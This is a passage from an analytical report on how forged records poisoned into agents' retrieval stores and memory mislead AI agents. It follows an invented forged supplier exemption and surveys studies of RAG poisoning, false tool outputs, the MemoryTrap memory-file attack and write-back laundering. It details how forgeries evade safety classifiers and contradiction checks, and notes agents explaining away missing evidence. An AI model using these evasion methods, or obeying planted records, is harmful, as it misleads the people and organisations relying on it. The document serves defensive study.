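These percentages are less reliable than they look. On Natural Questions, the searchable collection held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so almost any search would return something false. When Lu and colleagues later repeated the ToxicRAG attack on Llama 3 8B with what appear to be the same settings, it succeeded 71% of the time instead of 88%. The attacks may also have been tested on different sets of questions. Under these conditions, a five-point lead over AuthChain is weak evidence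 of a real difference, but the gap between 32% and 88% is too wide to dismiss.

A false update is more convincing when it gives a reason for the change, and this is the finding that applies best to decision records. The template that only labelled the old answer outdated was much less effective than the versions with an explanation. Nygard's format includes such an explanation in its context section, so a forger who fills in the form properly has to supply a reason. A forger who copies the usual layout will also name the approver and the earlier record. Genuine supersessions have all the same parts, so an agent can't distrust every record that has them without also ignoring real changes of policy.

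Models are good at following real changes. On the full LongMemEval benchmark, before any attack, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 93.6% of questions about facts that had changed correctly. An agent that uses a decision store needs that skill, and the same skill would lead it from DR-112 to DR-287.

Company decisions are an easier target than film casts in one respect. The training data of the models in the ToxicRAG test could have included many of the true answers, but no model has learned from public text what a particular company's security board decided about its encryption rules.

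### Accepting what the store returns

The ToxicRAG models were small, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested whether false entries would be accepted by nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worked as an agent with a tool for querying a knowledge graph about code. The researchers asked whether a function was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. The tool returned a chain of three false entries, one of which described a safety check that didn't exist in the code. With the genuine graph, an agent had correctly replied that it couldn't confirm any protection.

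The researchers ran 30 trials on each of nine models. One trial timed out, and the agent accepted the false claim in the other 269. The results were practically the same when they repeated the test with a live database instead of a fixed reply. In another test, a false entry advertised a newer version of a software package, and the models accepted it in all 270 trials.

The count of 269 acceptances includes six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers that the raters first marked as mixed. After a second look, the researchers counted them as acceptances because each answer concluded that the code was protected and added only general caveats. Counting those six as mixed gives an acceptance rate of 80% for that model and 98% (263 of 269) overall.

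The form of the question mattered far more. The main trials asked for a yes or no. When the researchers asked for an analysis of the function's security instead, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hedged more in these longer answers, so the low figures don't show that they had recognised a forgery. For a decision store, the yes-or-no result is probably the better guide, because employees mostly want to know whether they may do something.

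The quality of the forgery also mattered. None of the three models accepted entries with suspicious names. Entries with sensible names and a small slip, such as the wrong file type, succeeded in 15% to 32% of trials. When the names followed normal conventions and the entry mentioned a recognised security standard, all three models accepted it every time. A forger who can search the store can copy those conventions from real records.

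Models usually rejected some kinds of false content even when it was well made. The researchers planted code examples that skipped basic security precautions and presented them as the company's established pattern. Three models accepted these in only 0% to 20% of trials, because they recognised the code as bad practice. A planted decision that told staff to publish customer passwords would probably fail too. DR-287 is more plausible because companies do grant exemptions to suppliers, and a model can't tell from general knowledge that this company didn't.

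Some models' results also depended on how the data arrived. GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim in every trial when the researchers pasted it into the message as text, but accepted it in every trial when a tool returned it. Claude Opus 4.5's acceptance rate rose from 20% with pasted text to 100% with the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim almost every time either way. A company that tests its agent by pasting a false record into a chat window could therefore see the agent reject it, even though the agent might accept the same record from a tool in real use.

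A smaller experiment suggests that the layout of a tool's output affects whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts the claim. The model accepted it in 30 of 40 trials when the tool returned plain sentences, and in all 40 when the tool returned labelled fields. Decision stores usually return labelled fields.

The agents were also ready to explain away missing evidence. In a follow-up, an agent searched the team's work records for the invented safety check and found no mention of it. It kept its conclusion, reasoning that teams don't track every change. An agent that searched the board's minutes for the Norvane exemption might similarly decide that the minutes were incomplete.

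### An altered approval

The closest test of a forged approval used false fields in an existing entry. The earlier version of the entry listed the function as unprotected and left the "reviewedBy" field empty. The altered version listed the function as protected to a recognised standard and the security team as the reviewer. Three models were tested across 178 valid trials, half of which showed them both versions. They accepted the change in every trial except one, in which GPT-5-mini had seen both versions.

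Like the approver field in a decision record, a reviewer field names the people whose authority backs the entry. The models saw the history and interpreted it as a repair, in which someone had found the weakness, fixed it and had the fix reviewed. That interpretation is reasonable, because a real review would also have filled an empty field. Showing an agent the version history of DR-112 may therefore not help much if an attacker has changed the record's scope and added a new approval date.

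The experiment changed all three fields together, so it can't isolate the effect of the reviewer's name. These trials also presented the two versions as text within the question, but a run of ten trials per model that appears to have used the tool also gave 100% acceptance.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test human readers, and they point out that a human analyst might have trusted the same entries. An employee who looked up DR-287 without AI would see the same number, date and approver as the agent. The agent can spread the error faster and more widely, since it can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

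### What the agent could check

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, looked for a rule that predicts when an agent accepts a false claim. They studied agents that look for weaknesses in software using a library of 8,651 technical write-ups. They planted single write-ups containing a false claim and tested the agents on 11 exercises and 11 real vulnerabilities. The models were Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, though not every model faced every case.

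The difficulty of the task mattered less than the evidence available to the agent. Park and colleagues sort claims by what the agent can inspect and what the model knows from training. The right-hand column of the table extends their grouping to decision records.

| What could refute the claim | How often agents adopted it | Similar claim in a decision store |
|---|---|---|
| Material the agent can inspect | Almost never | A new record misquotes DR-112, which the agent can open |
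| The model's own knowledge | It depended on the model | A new record claims that a well-known privacy law no longer applies |
| Nothing the agent can reach | Almost always | A new record claims that the board exempted Norvane in November 2025 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers assigned the real vulnerabilities to these groups partly according to which claims the agents adopted. In some tests they also removed correct write-ups that would have competed with the false one. The idea is still persuasive, and it also explains why the models in the *Oracle Poisoning* trials rejected insecure code examples.

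The central claim of DR-287 belongs in the last row. The agent can open DR-112, but that record can't show that the exemption is false, because a board that required encryption in March could still grant an exemption in November. Only evidence outside the store's account of the decision, such as the minutes or the board members' memories, could show that.

This limits how much better models can help. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some of the claims that Claude Opus 4 had adopted because it knew more about the software, but a model can't learn what happened in a private meeting from public knowledge. A stronger model might still notice small signs of forgery. For example, DR-287 took a number left free by an abandoned draft, so the records on either side of it may be several months older. The agent would only see this if the search returned those records, and it normally has no reason to ask for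 them.

Claude Sonnet 5, which answered the questions in Karunanidhi's test, is the newest model in any of these experiments. Acceptance rates could well be different for later models, but an agent would still have the same reason to accept DR-287 as long as it has nothing to check the record against.

### The citation

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents treat a planted document as an authority, using an attack they call Semantic Norm Drift. They targeted a team of three agents that write reports for a company's management. One agent retrieves the governance policies, another summarises the obligations they impose, and the last writes the report. All three search a shared store, which held 90 genuine background documents, and each search returns the three closest matches.

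The researchers prepared 70 false documents, 50 on finance and 20 on health records, in the style of compliance policies. They designed each one to make the agents include an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, that data protection rules keep out of such reports. Some documents named the identifier, and others only described a procedure that implied it. The researchers ran the agents with and without each document and measured its effect as

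effect = share of outputs with the forbidden identifier when the document is present − share when it is absent.

An effect of 1 means that all three agents broke the rule because of the document. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and counted 65 of the 70 documents as valid cases. A valid document had to change the output of gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the five models, get past two specialised safety filters, and appear in the agents' search results. The average effect across the valid cases was 0.69 on gpt-oss-20b and between 0.51 and 0.64 on the other four models. In about a third of the cases, all three agents on gpt-oss-20b broke the rule.

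That model writes out its reasoning separately from its answer, so the researchers could see why it complied. In 59 of the 65 cases, the agent cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier. In the other six, the agent followed the document without mentioning it.

The 65 cases included only documents that had worked, so the figure of 59 describes how successful attacks work, not how often attacks succeed. The citations also appeared only in the reasoning, so readers of the management report could see the identifier but not which policy had caused its inclusion. The effect sizes depend on how violations are counted. In a check of the measure, a search for the exact field names gave a violation rate of 0.19, while a language model that judged the meaning of the outputs gave 0.88.

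This experiment comes closest of all these to an organisation's decision store. The documents were policies, the agents searched them for rules to follow, and the false ones had to compete with genuine ones. The store differed mainly in that it was small and its documents had no approver, canonical mark or supersession links. Those fields give an agent more to check, but a forger can also fill them in to make a false record look authoritative.

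An agent working from a decision store would show its citation to the employee. This is normally a safeguard, because language models sometimes invent sources or misreport real ones, and a reader can catch either mistake by opening the reference. For example, the employee might find that the cited record isn't in the store, or that DR-112 doesn't contain the exemption the agent cited it for.

The citation to DR-287 passes both checks because the record exists and exempts Norvane in the words the agent reported. Software that compares the answer with the retrieved text would also find every statement supported. By opening the source and reading the decision, the employee has verified only that the agent read the record correctly, though they can reasonably feel that they have verified the answer itself. The answer came from DR-287, so reading DR-287 again provides no independent evidence that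 the board ever met to discuss Norvane, and the link leads no further than the store.

None of these experiments measured whether people trust a cited answer more, so this account of how readers respond rests on reasoning about what a citation can show. There is some indirect evidence that a reader can miss a false record. Ahad and colleagues had three people rate the machine-written planted documents as if they were reviewing submissions to a compliance library. The raters didn't know the study was about security. The researchers kept only the documents the raters found plausible and not very worrying, so the test shows that such documents can be made, but not how many forgeries a careful reader would catch.

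Other kinds of tampering lead to different citations. If someone has narrowed the scope of DR-112, the agent cites a number that staff know and that older emails and contracts mention, so the answer may look even safer than one citing an unfamiliar record. If someone has made DR-058 current again, the agent cites a text that the company approved in 2022, and the wording would match an old copy. If someone has deleted DR-112, the agent may cite nothing and tell the employee only that it found no rule.

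A citation does help a reader who knows what happened. A member of the security board who saw DR-287 cited in an answer would know at once that the board had never approved it. But most people who ask the agent about Norvane weren't at the board's meetings, so they couldn't tell this from the citation.

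## How a false decision spreads into later records

Employees also ask agents to write documents. In January 2026, the purchasing team at the invented company has an agent draft its yearly review of Norvane. The agent retrieves DR-287 and writes that Norvane may receive unencrypted customer exports, citing the record. The software saves the review in the store. In April, another agent condenses the reviews of 40 suppliers into a two-page summary. It describes Norvane as "exempt from export encryption" and drops the citation to save space.

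In June, an employee asks whether Norvane still has its exemption. The search returns the false record, DR-287, along with the review and the summary, which repeat its claim and were added through write-back. The agent replies that three company documents confirm the exemption.

### Three documents with one origin

```
DR-287 (planted, November 2025)
   |
   |  an agent cites it
   v
Review of Norvane (January 2026)
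   |
   |  an agent condenses it and drops the reference
   v
Supplier summary (April 2026)
```

The June agent receives the three texts without the arrows. It could work out that the review depends on DR-287, because the review cites it, but the summary doesn't refer to the review or DR-287.

Agreement between documents is good evidence when their writers found things out separately. In terms of odds,

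odds after reading = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃,

where each L is how many times more likely a document is to exist if the board granted the exemption than if it didn't, given the documents already counted. Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the board exempted Norvane, and thinks a record of an exemption is ten times as likely to exist if the board really granted it. Reading DR-287 moves the odds to 10 to 20, a probability of 33%. Three independent documents of the same quality would move them to 1,000 to 20, or 98%.

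But the January agent would have copied DR-287 whether or not the board had ever discussed Norvane. L₂ and L₃ are therefore both 1, and the auditor should still be at 33% after reading all three documents.

The review would be stronger evidence of the exemption if its writer had phoned a board member to confirm it before repeating it. Repetition is not a sign of forgery either, since people also copy genuine decisions into reviews and summaries. An agent that distrusted every repeated claim would distrust the decisions the company uses most.

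### How the origin gets lost

In the example, the false exemption gains authority twice. The review repeats a claim of unknown origin as a statement in the purchasing team's own report, and the summary then drops the only reference back to the original claim. This is provenance laundering, which happens when people or programs summarise, copy or repeat a record and its untrusted origin is lost or replaced by a more trusted one.

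A false decision is likely to spread through summaries. Dash and colleagues point out that models treat repetition as a sign of importance when they compress a long session. A claim that appears in both DR-287 and the review is therefore more likely to reach the summary than one that appears once.

A system that labels untrusted content can lose the label between sessions. Ahad and colleagues tested one such system, FIDES, on 110 pairings of a planted document with a model. The attack could do harm in 101 of them. FIDES stopped 99 of those attacks in the session when the document arrived but none in the next session, because it had kept the label in the running program instead of storing it with the document.

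Saving the label with the document solves that problem but not the one in the April summary. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can absorb a claim from an external document and then enter the store as an internal document. They call this an open weakness of their labelling method and did not measure how often it happens.

### How often the copies come back

The best measurement of write-back comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows planted content through a series of office tasks. In the main test, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna worked through 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions, each series in one area such as banking or travel. One tool result in the first session contained a planted instruction. The agent then did ordinary tasks, starting each session with only the request and whatever its memory system retrieved.

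After each session, the software saved the agent's messages, tool calls and final reply, but not the memories the agent had retrieved, so retrieving a memory couldn't by itself create a new copy. New copies appeared when the agent repeated the planted content in its work, or when the memory system rewrote an existing entry to include it.

Yang and colleagues traced the planted content in each later session to either the first session's entries or later copies. The table covers only sessions in which the search returned planted content. The last column gives results from a repeat of the test, after another model had reworded the instruction to make it more effective against each memory system.

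| Memory system | Original only | Later copies only | Both | Any later copies, reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% | 37% |
| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% | 52% |

With the original wording, the agent saw at least one copy in 18% to 40% of these sessions. It mostly saw the copy together with the original, as in the June search.

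Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement or a precedent. The results are consistent with this. On Letta, for instance, rewording the instruction raised the share of sessions with copies of it, and the agent carried it out in 64% of the sessions where it came back, up from 24%. But the new wording may simply have been more persuasive. An agent that obeys an instruction also tends to leave copies of it, so the copies could just as easily be a result of the agent's obedience as a cause.

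The effect was weaker when the memory already held many conversations. In another test, which mixed tasks from all four areas, the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then followed the reworded instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never did so with Letta. But with Memora, 45% of the series contained at least one affected task. Even a low rate per task matters for a decision store, because one affected report can stay on file for years.

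All of this happened in a sandbox, and the planted content contained instructions for the agent. A false decision might spread more or less readily than those instructions did. DR-287 contains no instructions, but an agent writing a supplier review has an obvious reason to repeat what it found about the supplier.

### Twenty sessions with a poisoned store

Ahad and colleagues describe the whole process as a "Trust Laundering Chain" with four steps:

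1. **Write.** The attacker uploads a document that looks like company policy, and the safety filters let it through.
2. **Store.** The software files the document without recording where it came from, so it has the same standing as every genuine policy.
3. **Retrieve.** In each later session, the search returns the document because its wording suits the agents' questions.
4. **Comply.** An agent treats the document as authoritative and produces an output that breaks the real rules, and the filters pass that too.

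The software saves the agents' outputs in the same store after each session, so the later steps can repeat without the attacker doing anything more.

To see how the effect changed over time, Ahad and colleagues ran their three report-writing agents through 20 simulated sessions. They used 14 of their most effective planted documents with four models, making 56 pairs, and checked the outputs at sessions 0, 5, 10 and 20. Their measure, the Safety Degradation Ratio, is

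SDR(T) = (1 − v(T)) / (1 − v(0)),

where v(T) is the share of outputs at session T that contain the forbidden customer or patient identifier. If 40% of outputs were safe at session 0 and 8% at session 5, the ratio would be 0.2.

| Session | Store with the planted document | Clean store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.185 | about 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |

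By session 5, safety in the poisoned store had fallen to 19.3% of its session 0 level, and it barely changed after that. The planted document was already affecting the agents in session 0, so this figure leaves out the initial damage.

Agents can change their behaviour without an attack. Every session adds more of their own reports to the store, and Ahad and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents became less safe as they accumulated harmless memories. To test for this, they ran the same agents, with the same write-back, on a clean store without the planted document. Safety there rose by about 14%, so ordinary drift can't explain the fall in the poisoned store. Dividing the poisoned ratio by the clean one, using the averages in the table, gives about 0.17. The researchers report 0.179 and attribute the difference to a different weighting of the pairs.

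The ratio is undefined if every output already breaks the rule at session 0, and it swings widely if nearly every output does. The researchers made such cases more likely by choosing documents that worked strongly from the start. The plain difference is easier to interpret. At session 20, the share of outputs with a forbidden identifier was 70 percentage points higher with the planted document than without it, averaged over 55 pairs after the researchers removed one outlier. That is a large effect, but it comes from 14 hand-picked documents and doesn't describe a typical forgery.

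It is unclear how much of this comes from write-back. The planted document stayed in the store throughout, so agents at session 20 could still retrieve the original rather than a copy. The further fall after session 0 suggests that the saved reports made things worse, but both stores in the comparison had write-back on. Testing a poisoned store with write-back off would help separate the effect of the saved reports from that of the planted document. The researchers also looked for amplification but found little room for it, because in 59% of pairs a single agent was already breaking the rule every time by session 10.

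### From one project or person to another

The clearest case from a deployed product involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps notes on a user's projects and preferences. Cisco researchers found that a downloaded software package could rewrite those notes, a flaw they named MemoryTrap. One of them describes the finding in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

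In the demonstration, a user asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project. The agent offers to install the project's packages, and the user agrees. A script in one package then overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer, along with a setting that applies to all of them. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. This gave the attacker's text the same authority as the user's own notes. The text affected unrelated projects and survived a restart. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives access to a service, it recommended writing the key directly into the project's source code and gave no warning.

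Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. From version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer places user memories in the system prompt. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the computer, including any script running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

Cisco demonstrated that a poisoned memory can spread between one user's projects and sessions. Spread between people is more speculative. Cisco's researchers mention that a poisoned agent could pass insecure habits on to team members who use the same tools. One of them, Idan Habler, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory can reach another user's chat or a subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task), and that an agent reading another's memory inherits its errors. He gives no measurements for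 either claim.

A shared decision store removes most of the difficulty of spreading a false decision. Claude Code's notes belong to one person, so a false note spreads only if something passes it to a colleague. Every agent in the company can read DR-287 from the day someone plants it, and the purchasing team's review passes it on to people who would never have searched for encryption rules.

### False records that wait for a question

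A planted record can also lie unused for months. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hidden in Memory*, using false memories about a user that an assistant saves after reading a manipulated document. They placed 400 such memories among harmless ones and began new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges in the table cover six assistant models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

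| Type of session | Request | False memory retrieved | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Conversation | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Task with tools | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Task with tools | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

Most unrelated requests don't retrieve the false memory, but a related one usually does, so the delay needs no timer or secret trigger. DR-287 would probably behave similarly. An employee who tests the agent with questions about travel expenses or office leases would get correct answers and have no reason to suspect the store.

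These figures assume that the assistant has already saved the false memory. If attempts that failed at that stage are included, the attack succeeded for 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tasks. The models differed greatly in how often they saved false memories. When the model managed its own memory, for example, GPT-5.4 saved 97% of the false memories aimed at tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

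Most of this work was simulated, but Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 22 of 25. These tests confirm that deployed products can save false memories, but the counts aren't general success rates because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments. The evidence on whether assistants retrieve and use these memories months later still comes from simulation.

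Two researchers, at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary, followed agents with memory through 2,614 simulated attack sequences. The Regina researcher describes the study in an article republished by Stuff. Some attacks waited for a trigger and others changed the agent's behaviour slowly, and tests that judged one step at a time could miss both kinds. An agent could also look worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack took effect, so a good test result shortly after a suspicious document arrives is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The article gives no success rates, so the study is useful as a warning about how to test agents but not as a measure of risk.

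An agent can't copy a false record until a search returns it. Until January, DR-287 was the only record of the exemption, so removing it would have removed the exemption from the store. The purchasing team then asked for a general review of Norvane. Nobody on the team had asked about encryption, but the search returned DR-287 because it named the supplier, and the agent copied the exemption into a report that would remain after DR-287 was removed.

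## Detecting false decisions by their content and use

The company needs a way to spot suspicious records like DR-287 before an agent copies them and gives a wrong answer. The methods in the table don't require proof of who wrote a record.

| Method | What it reads | What it tests | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content screening | The new record alone | Whether the text resembles an attack | A decision to accept or refuse |
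| Plausibility check | The record's fields, and outside lists such as the staff directory | Whether the details fit known facts | A list of mismatches |
| Contradiction check | The new record and the existing ones | Whether it conflicts with a current decision | A risk score, or a conflict for a person to settle |
| Consensus check | All the records retrieved for one question | Whether one record leads to a different conclusion from the rest | Records to leave out of the answer |
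| Usage monitoring | The log of searches | Whether unusually varied questions retrieve the record | Records to review |

### Screening the text

The memory system that accepted all 360 of Karunanidhi's false statements screens every entry in four stages. The first checks length and format. The second looks for passwords, card numbers and other secrets, and the third applies fixed rules for commands that try to override the model's instructions. The fourth uses a language model to classify the text. The system flags an entry if any stage flags it.

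This screening works well against the attacks it was built for. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the last stage, it caught 83.2% of 250 examples of indirect prompt injection. The search for secrets caught most of these, 155 in all, because they happened to contain text resembling passwords. The rules for spotting commands caught none of the 250.

The paper's abstract pairs the recall of 0.832 with a false positive rate of 1.5% on harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. But the 1.5% is the rate for the first three stages, which had a recall of only 0.620. The full pipeline flagged 3.5% of those sentences and about 0.1% of ordinary text. Two other detectors flagged 42.8% of the same harmless sentences, so a company using either of them might refuse many genuine decisions about security.

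Karunanidhi doubts that a better filter would have caught the 360 false statements, because it would need evidence from outside the text, as in the playlist example. The April summary that called Norvane exempt poses the same problem. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that when an agent summarises planted content, the result is a real summary, and its text looks just like a summary of genuine content.

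Ahad and colleagues tested four ready-made safety classifiers on their 70 planted policy documents. Each classifier checked the document on arrival and again at each of the three agents' searches, then checked the final report. The abstract reports zero detections, but the detailed results show that only two classifiers flagged nothing.

| Classifier | What its developer trained it to find | Documents flagged on arrival | Final reports flagged |
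|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard (ServiceNow) | Memory poisoning and attacks on agents | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Harmful content and attempts to bypass safety rules | 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | 13 general categories of harm | 0% | 20% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Adversarial prompts | 14% | 30% |

A flag on a final report comes after an agent has followed the false policy, though it could still stop the report from reaching a reader. Ahad and colleagues give no matching figures for reports written from a clean store, so the 20% and 30% may include flags that these classifiers would have raised anyway. The counts also don't quite agree. The paper says that 54 of the 70 documents passed every check by all four classifiers, but if WildGuard flagged 30% of the final reports, at most 49 could have passed.

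The classifiers seem to respond mainly to the form of the text, so they have little to detect in a planted decision written in the company's usual format. When the researchers rewrote five of the documents as blunt commands, without the regulatory language, WildGuard flagged four, and AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged one each. All four classifiers also caught all ten examples modelled on two earlier attacks, one of which was MINJA.

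### Details that a forger can get wrong

Karunanidhi's argument is weaker for a decision record than for a bare fact, because a decision record contains many claims besides the decision. A filter may be unable to check whether the board exempted Norvane, but it can check whether the board met that week.

| Mistake in a false record | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A date that doesn't exist, such as 31 November | The record alone |
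| An approver who had already left the company | The staff directory, with leaving dates |
| A board decision on a day without a meeting | The board's calendar |
| An approver without power over the subject | The company's list of who may decide what |
| A number that doesn't fit the date | The neighbouring records |
| A link that supersedes a record already replaced | The store itself |

Only the first of these is visible in the text. The others show up only when the software compares the text with something the forger may not control, which fits Karunanidhi's point about outside evidence. Such comparisons can still be easy, because the software needs only a staff list or a calendar, not the true decision.

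DR-287 might fail the number check, because it reused an abandoned draft's number and the records numbered just before and after it may be months older. An agent has little reason to look up those records, but software can compare every new record with the ones on either side.

A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove forgery. A secretary who writes up a decision three months late may create the same gap between number and date, and a typing error can produce an impossible date. The checks also miss a forger who chooses a real meeting and a current approver. Nor do they catch someone who narrows the scope of DR-112 or makes DR-058 current again, because the number, date and approver all remain genuine. The checks are worth having because they take so little effort, but none of the experiments in this section measured how many false decisions they would catch.

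### Conflicts with existing decisions

A contradiction check compares a new record with the decisions already in force. A good check should detect that DR-287 permits something DR-112 forbids.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with other defences on 1,227 cases in which false content enters an agent's memory and affects a later task. The comparison covered ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash, and three ways of organising memory. In some cases, a single entry openly overwrites a fact, preference, instruction or state. In others, several entries look harmless separately but mislead the agent together. In the rest, an entry has no effect until a particular situation arises.

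The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | All cases | Single open overwrite | Several harmless-looking entries | Entry that waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Novelty filter, which looks for unfamiliar words and addresses | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| PromptGuard, a prompt injection detector | 27.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
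| Contradiction check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model as judge | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Contradiction check, novelty filter and source weighting | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Of the single defences, the contradiction check worked best against open overwrites, but it was much weaker when the harm depended on a combination of entries or a later situation. For example, one record in a decision store might create a class of trusted processors, another might add Norvane to that class, and a third might relax encryption for the whole class. Only the third record conflicts with DR-112, and it doesn't mention Norvane.

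These results look far better than Karunanidhi's zero out of 360, partly because a contradiction check can compare a claim with earlier entries, while Karunanidhi's pipeline assessed each text by itself. The attacks also differed. Gao and colleagues' examples include instructions to copy reports to an outside address, which a filter can flag as suspicious without checking whether a claim is true.

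The check's scoring rule shows why the good result may not carry over to decision records. For a new entry x and a trusted older entry m, the risk is

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u),

where a measures how far their words overlap, s indicates that they give different web addresses, email addresses or similar identifiers, and u indicates update language such as "replace". The software refuses the entry if the risk exceeds 0.58.

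Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1. An entry that redirects the agent to a new web address and contains the word "replace" gets 0.55 from the last two terms, so an overlap of 7% is enough for refusal. DR-287 contains no addresses, so even if "supersedes" counts as update language, its overlap with DR-112 would have to exceed 84% for refusal. A forger who writes a new context section will probably stay below that. A language model that compares the meaning of the two records should be better at finding the conflict.

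Finding the conflict doesn't settle which record to believe. If the security board had really exempted Norvane, the genuine record would also contradict DR-112, because a supersession is meant to change an earlier decision. Rejecting every contradiction would prevent the company from ever replacing its first decision on a subject, while always accepting the newer record would let in DR-287.

The store therefore needs an authority check after the contradiction check. Software can hold back the new record and send the security board a request to confirm that it approved the change, using a contact address that doesn't come from the record. A cryptographic signature could automate part of this check. The contradiction check is still useful because it selects the records that need an authority check, including honest mistakes such as a postponed exemption that someone recorded as approved.

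Some tampering produces no conflict. A false decision contradicts nothing if it is the company's first on a new subject, and a deleted record leaves nothing to compare. Restoring DR-058 does conflict with DR-112, and there is an extra clue in that case, because the supposedly current text matches text the store has already marked as superseded.

### The cost of refusing genuine updates

In Gao and colleagues' runs without an attack, agents completed 94.4% of tasks correctly with no defence and 93.7% with the contradiction check. These runs can't show how often the contradiction check or the novelty filter would refuse a genuine change of policy, because the software wrote only background entries to memory, and both filters accept those automatically.

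The researchers set adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of genuine entries in a separate calibration set. A filter that met this target could still reject about 15% of genuine records, or 60 in a store of 400. If it rejected the record of a board decision that replaced an earlier one, an agent might go on citing the earlier decision.

A low attack rate can be misleading. In a separate control experiment, where the questions depended on genuine updates, one "defence" refused every new entry. The attacker's success fell to 3.7%, lower than the overall figure for any defence in the main comparison, but the agents answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly.

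### Agreement among retrieved records

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a false record can look harmless alone and mislead an agent only in a particular context. The software therefore waits until a question arrives to check the records. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the model reasons from each retrieved record separately, and the software removes any record that leads to reasoning that deviates from the consensus. It also saves the deviating reasoning as a lesson about mistakes to avoid.

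Checking records for agreement suits a memory full of similar past cases, where one false case stands out. A decision store may have no majority to consult, because it holds only one canonical record on each question. When the search returns a single record, the adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check, since agreement is undefined for one record. If the search returns DR-112 and DR-287, the two records disagree and neither has a majority.

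By June, DR-287, the purchasing team's review and the supplier summary all support the exemption, and only DR-112 opposes it. A simple majority would remove DR-112, the only genuine decision, and the software could then save that decision's reasoning as an error. Karamchandani and colleagues report that A-MemGuard works against attackers who add few entries but fails when an attacker adds so many consistent forgeries that they become the consensus. In the Norvane example, the company's own agents supply the extra support for the exemption.

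Ahad and colleagues tried A-MemGuard on policy documents, where it caught 7 of 14 planted documents and blocked 8 of 10 genuine ones. They attribute this to checks designed for openly adversarial wording. A simpler explanation might be that genuine policies on different subjects lead to different reasoning, so disagreement among them is normal. The sample is too small for a precise false positive rate, but a filter that blocks most genuine policies would make a decision store useless.

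*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits A-MemGuard with stopping more than 95% of attacks. But the survey names the wrong authors for A-MemGuard and describes it as a check on entries before they are saved, so the figure deserves little weight. Even if the figure is right for some kinds of agent memory, Ahad and colleagues tested a setup closer to a decision store.

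*MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, uses metadata, the data about each entry rather than its text, to look for coordinated false entries. A group of entries written by one account within a few minutes might look suspicious even if every text is plausible. This could help against someone who floods the store with forgeries. But DR-287 arrived alone, and the documents that repeat it came from ordinary office work over several months.

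### Which questions retrieve a record

Ahad and colleagues also propose retrieval concentration monitoring, which examines the questions that bring up a record instead of the record's content. Each planted document in their main experiment had to influence three agents with different jobs. They reasoned that such a document would appear in more varied searches than a genuine policy, which would appear for only one kind of question.

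For a document m and n kinds of question, the score is

WRC(m) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(qᵢ, qⱼ), summed over ordered pairs of different questions that both retrieve m.

Here d is the distance between the vectors of two questions, which ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). A document scores high if very different questions retrieve it, and zero if only one kind of question does.

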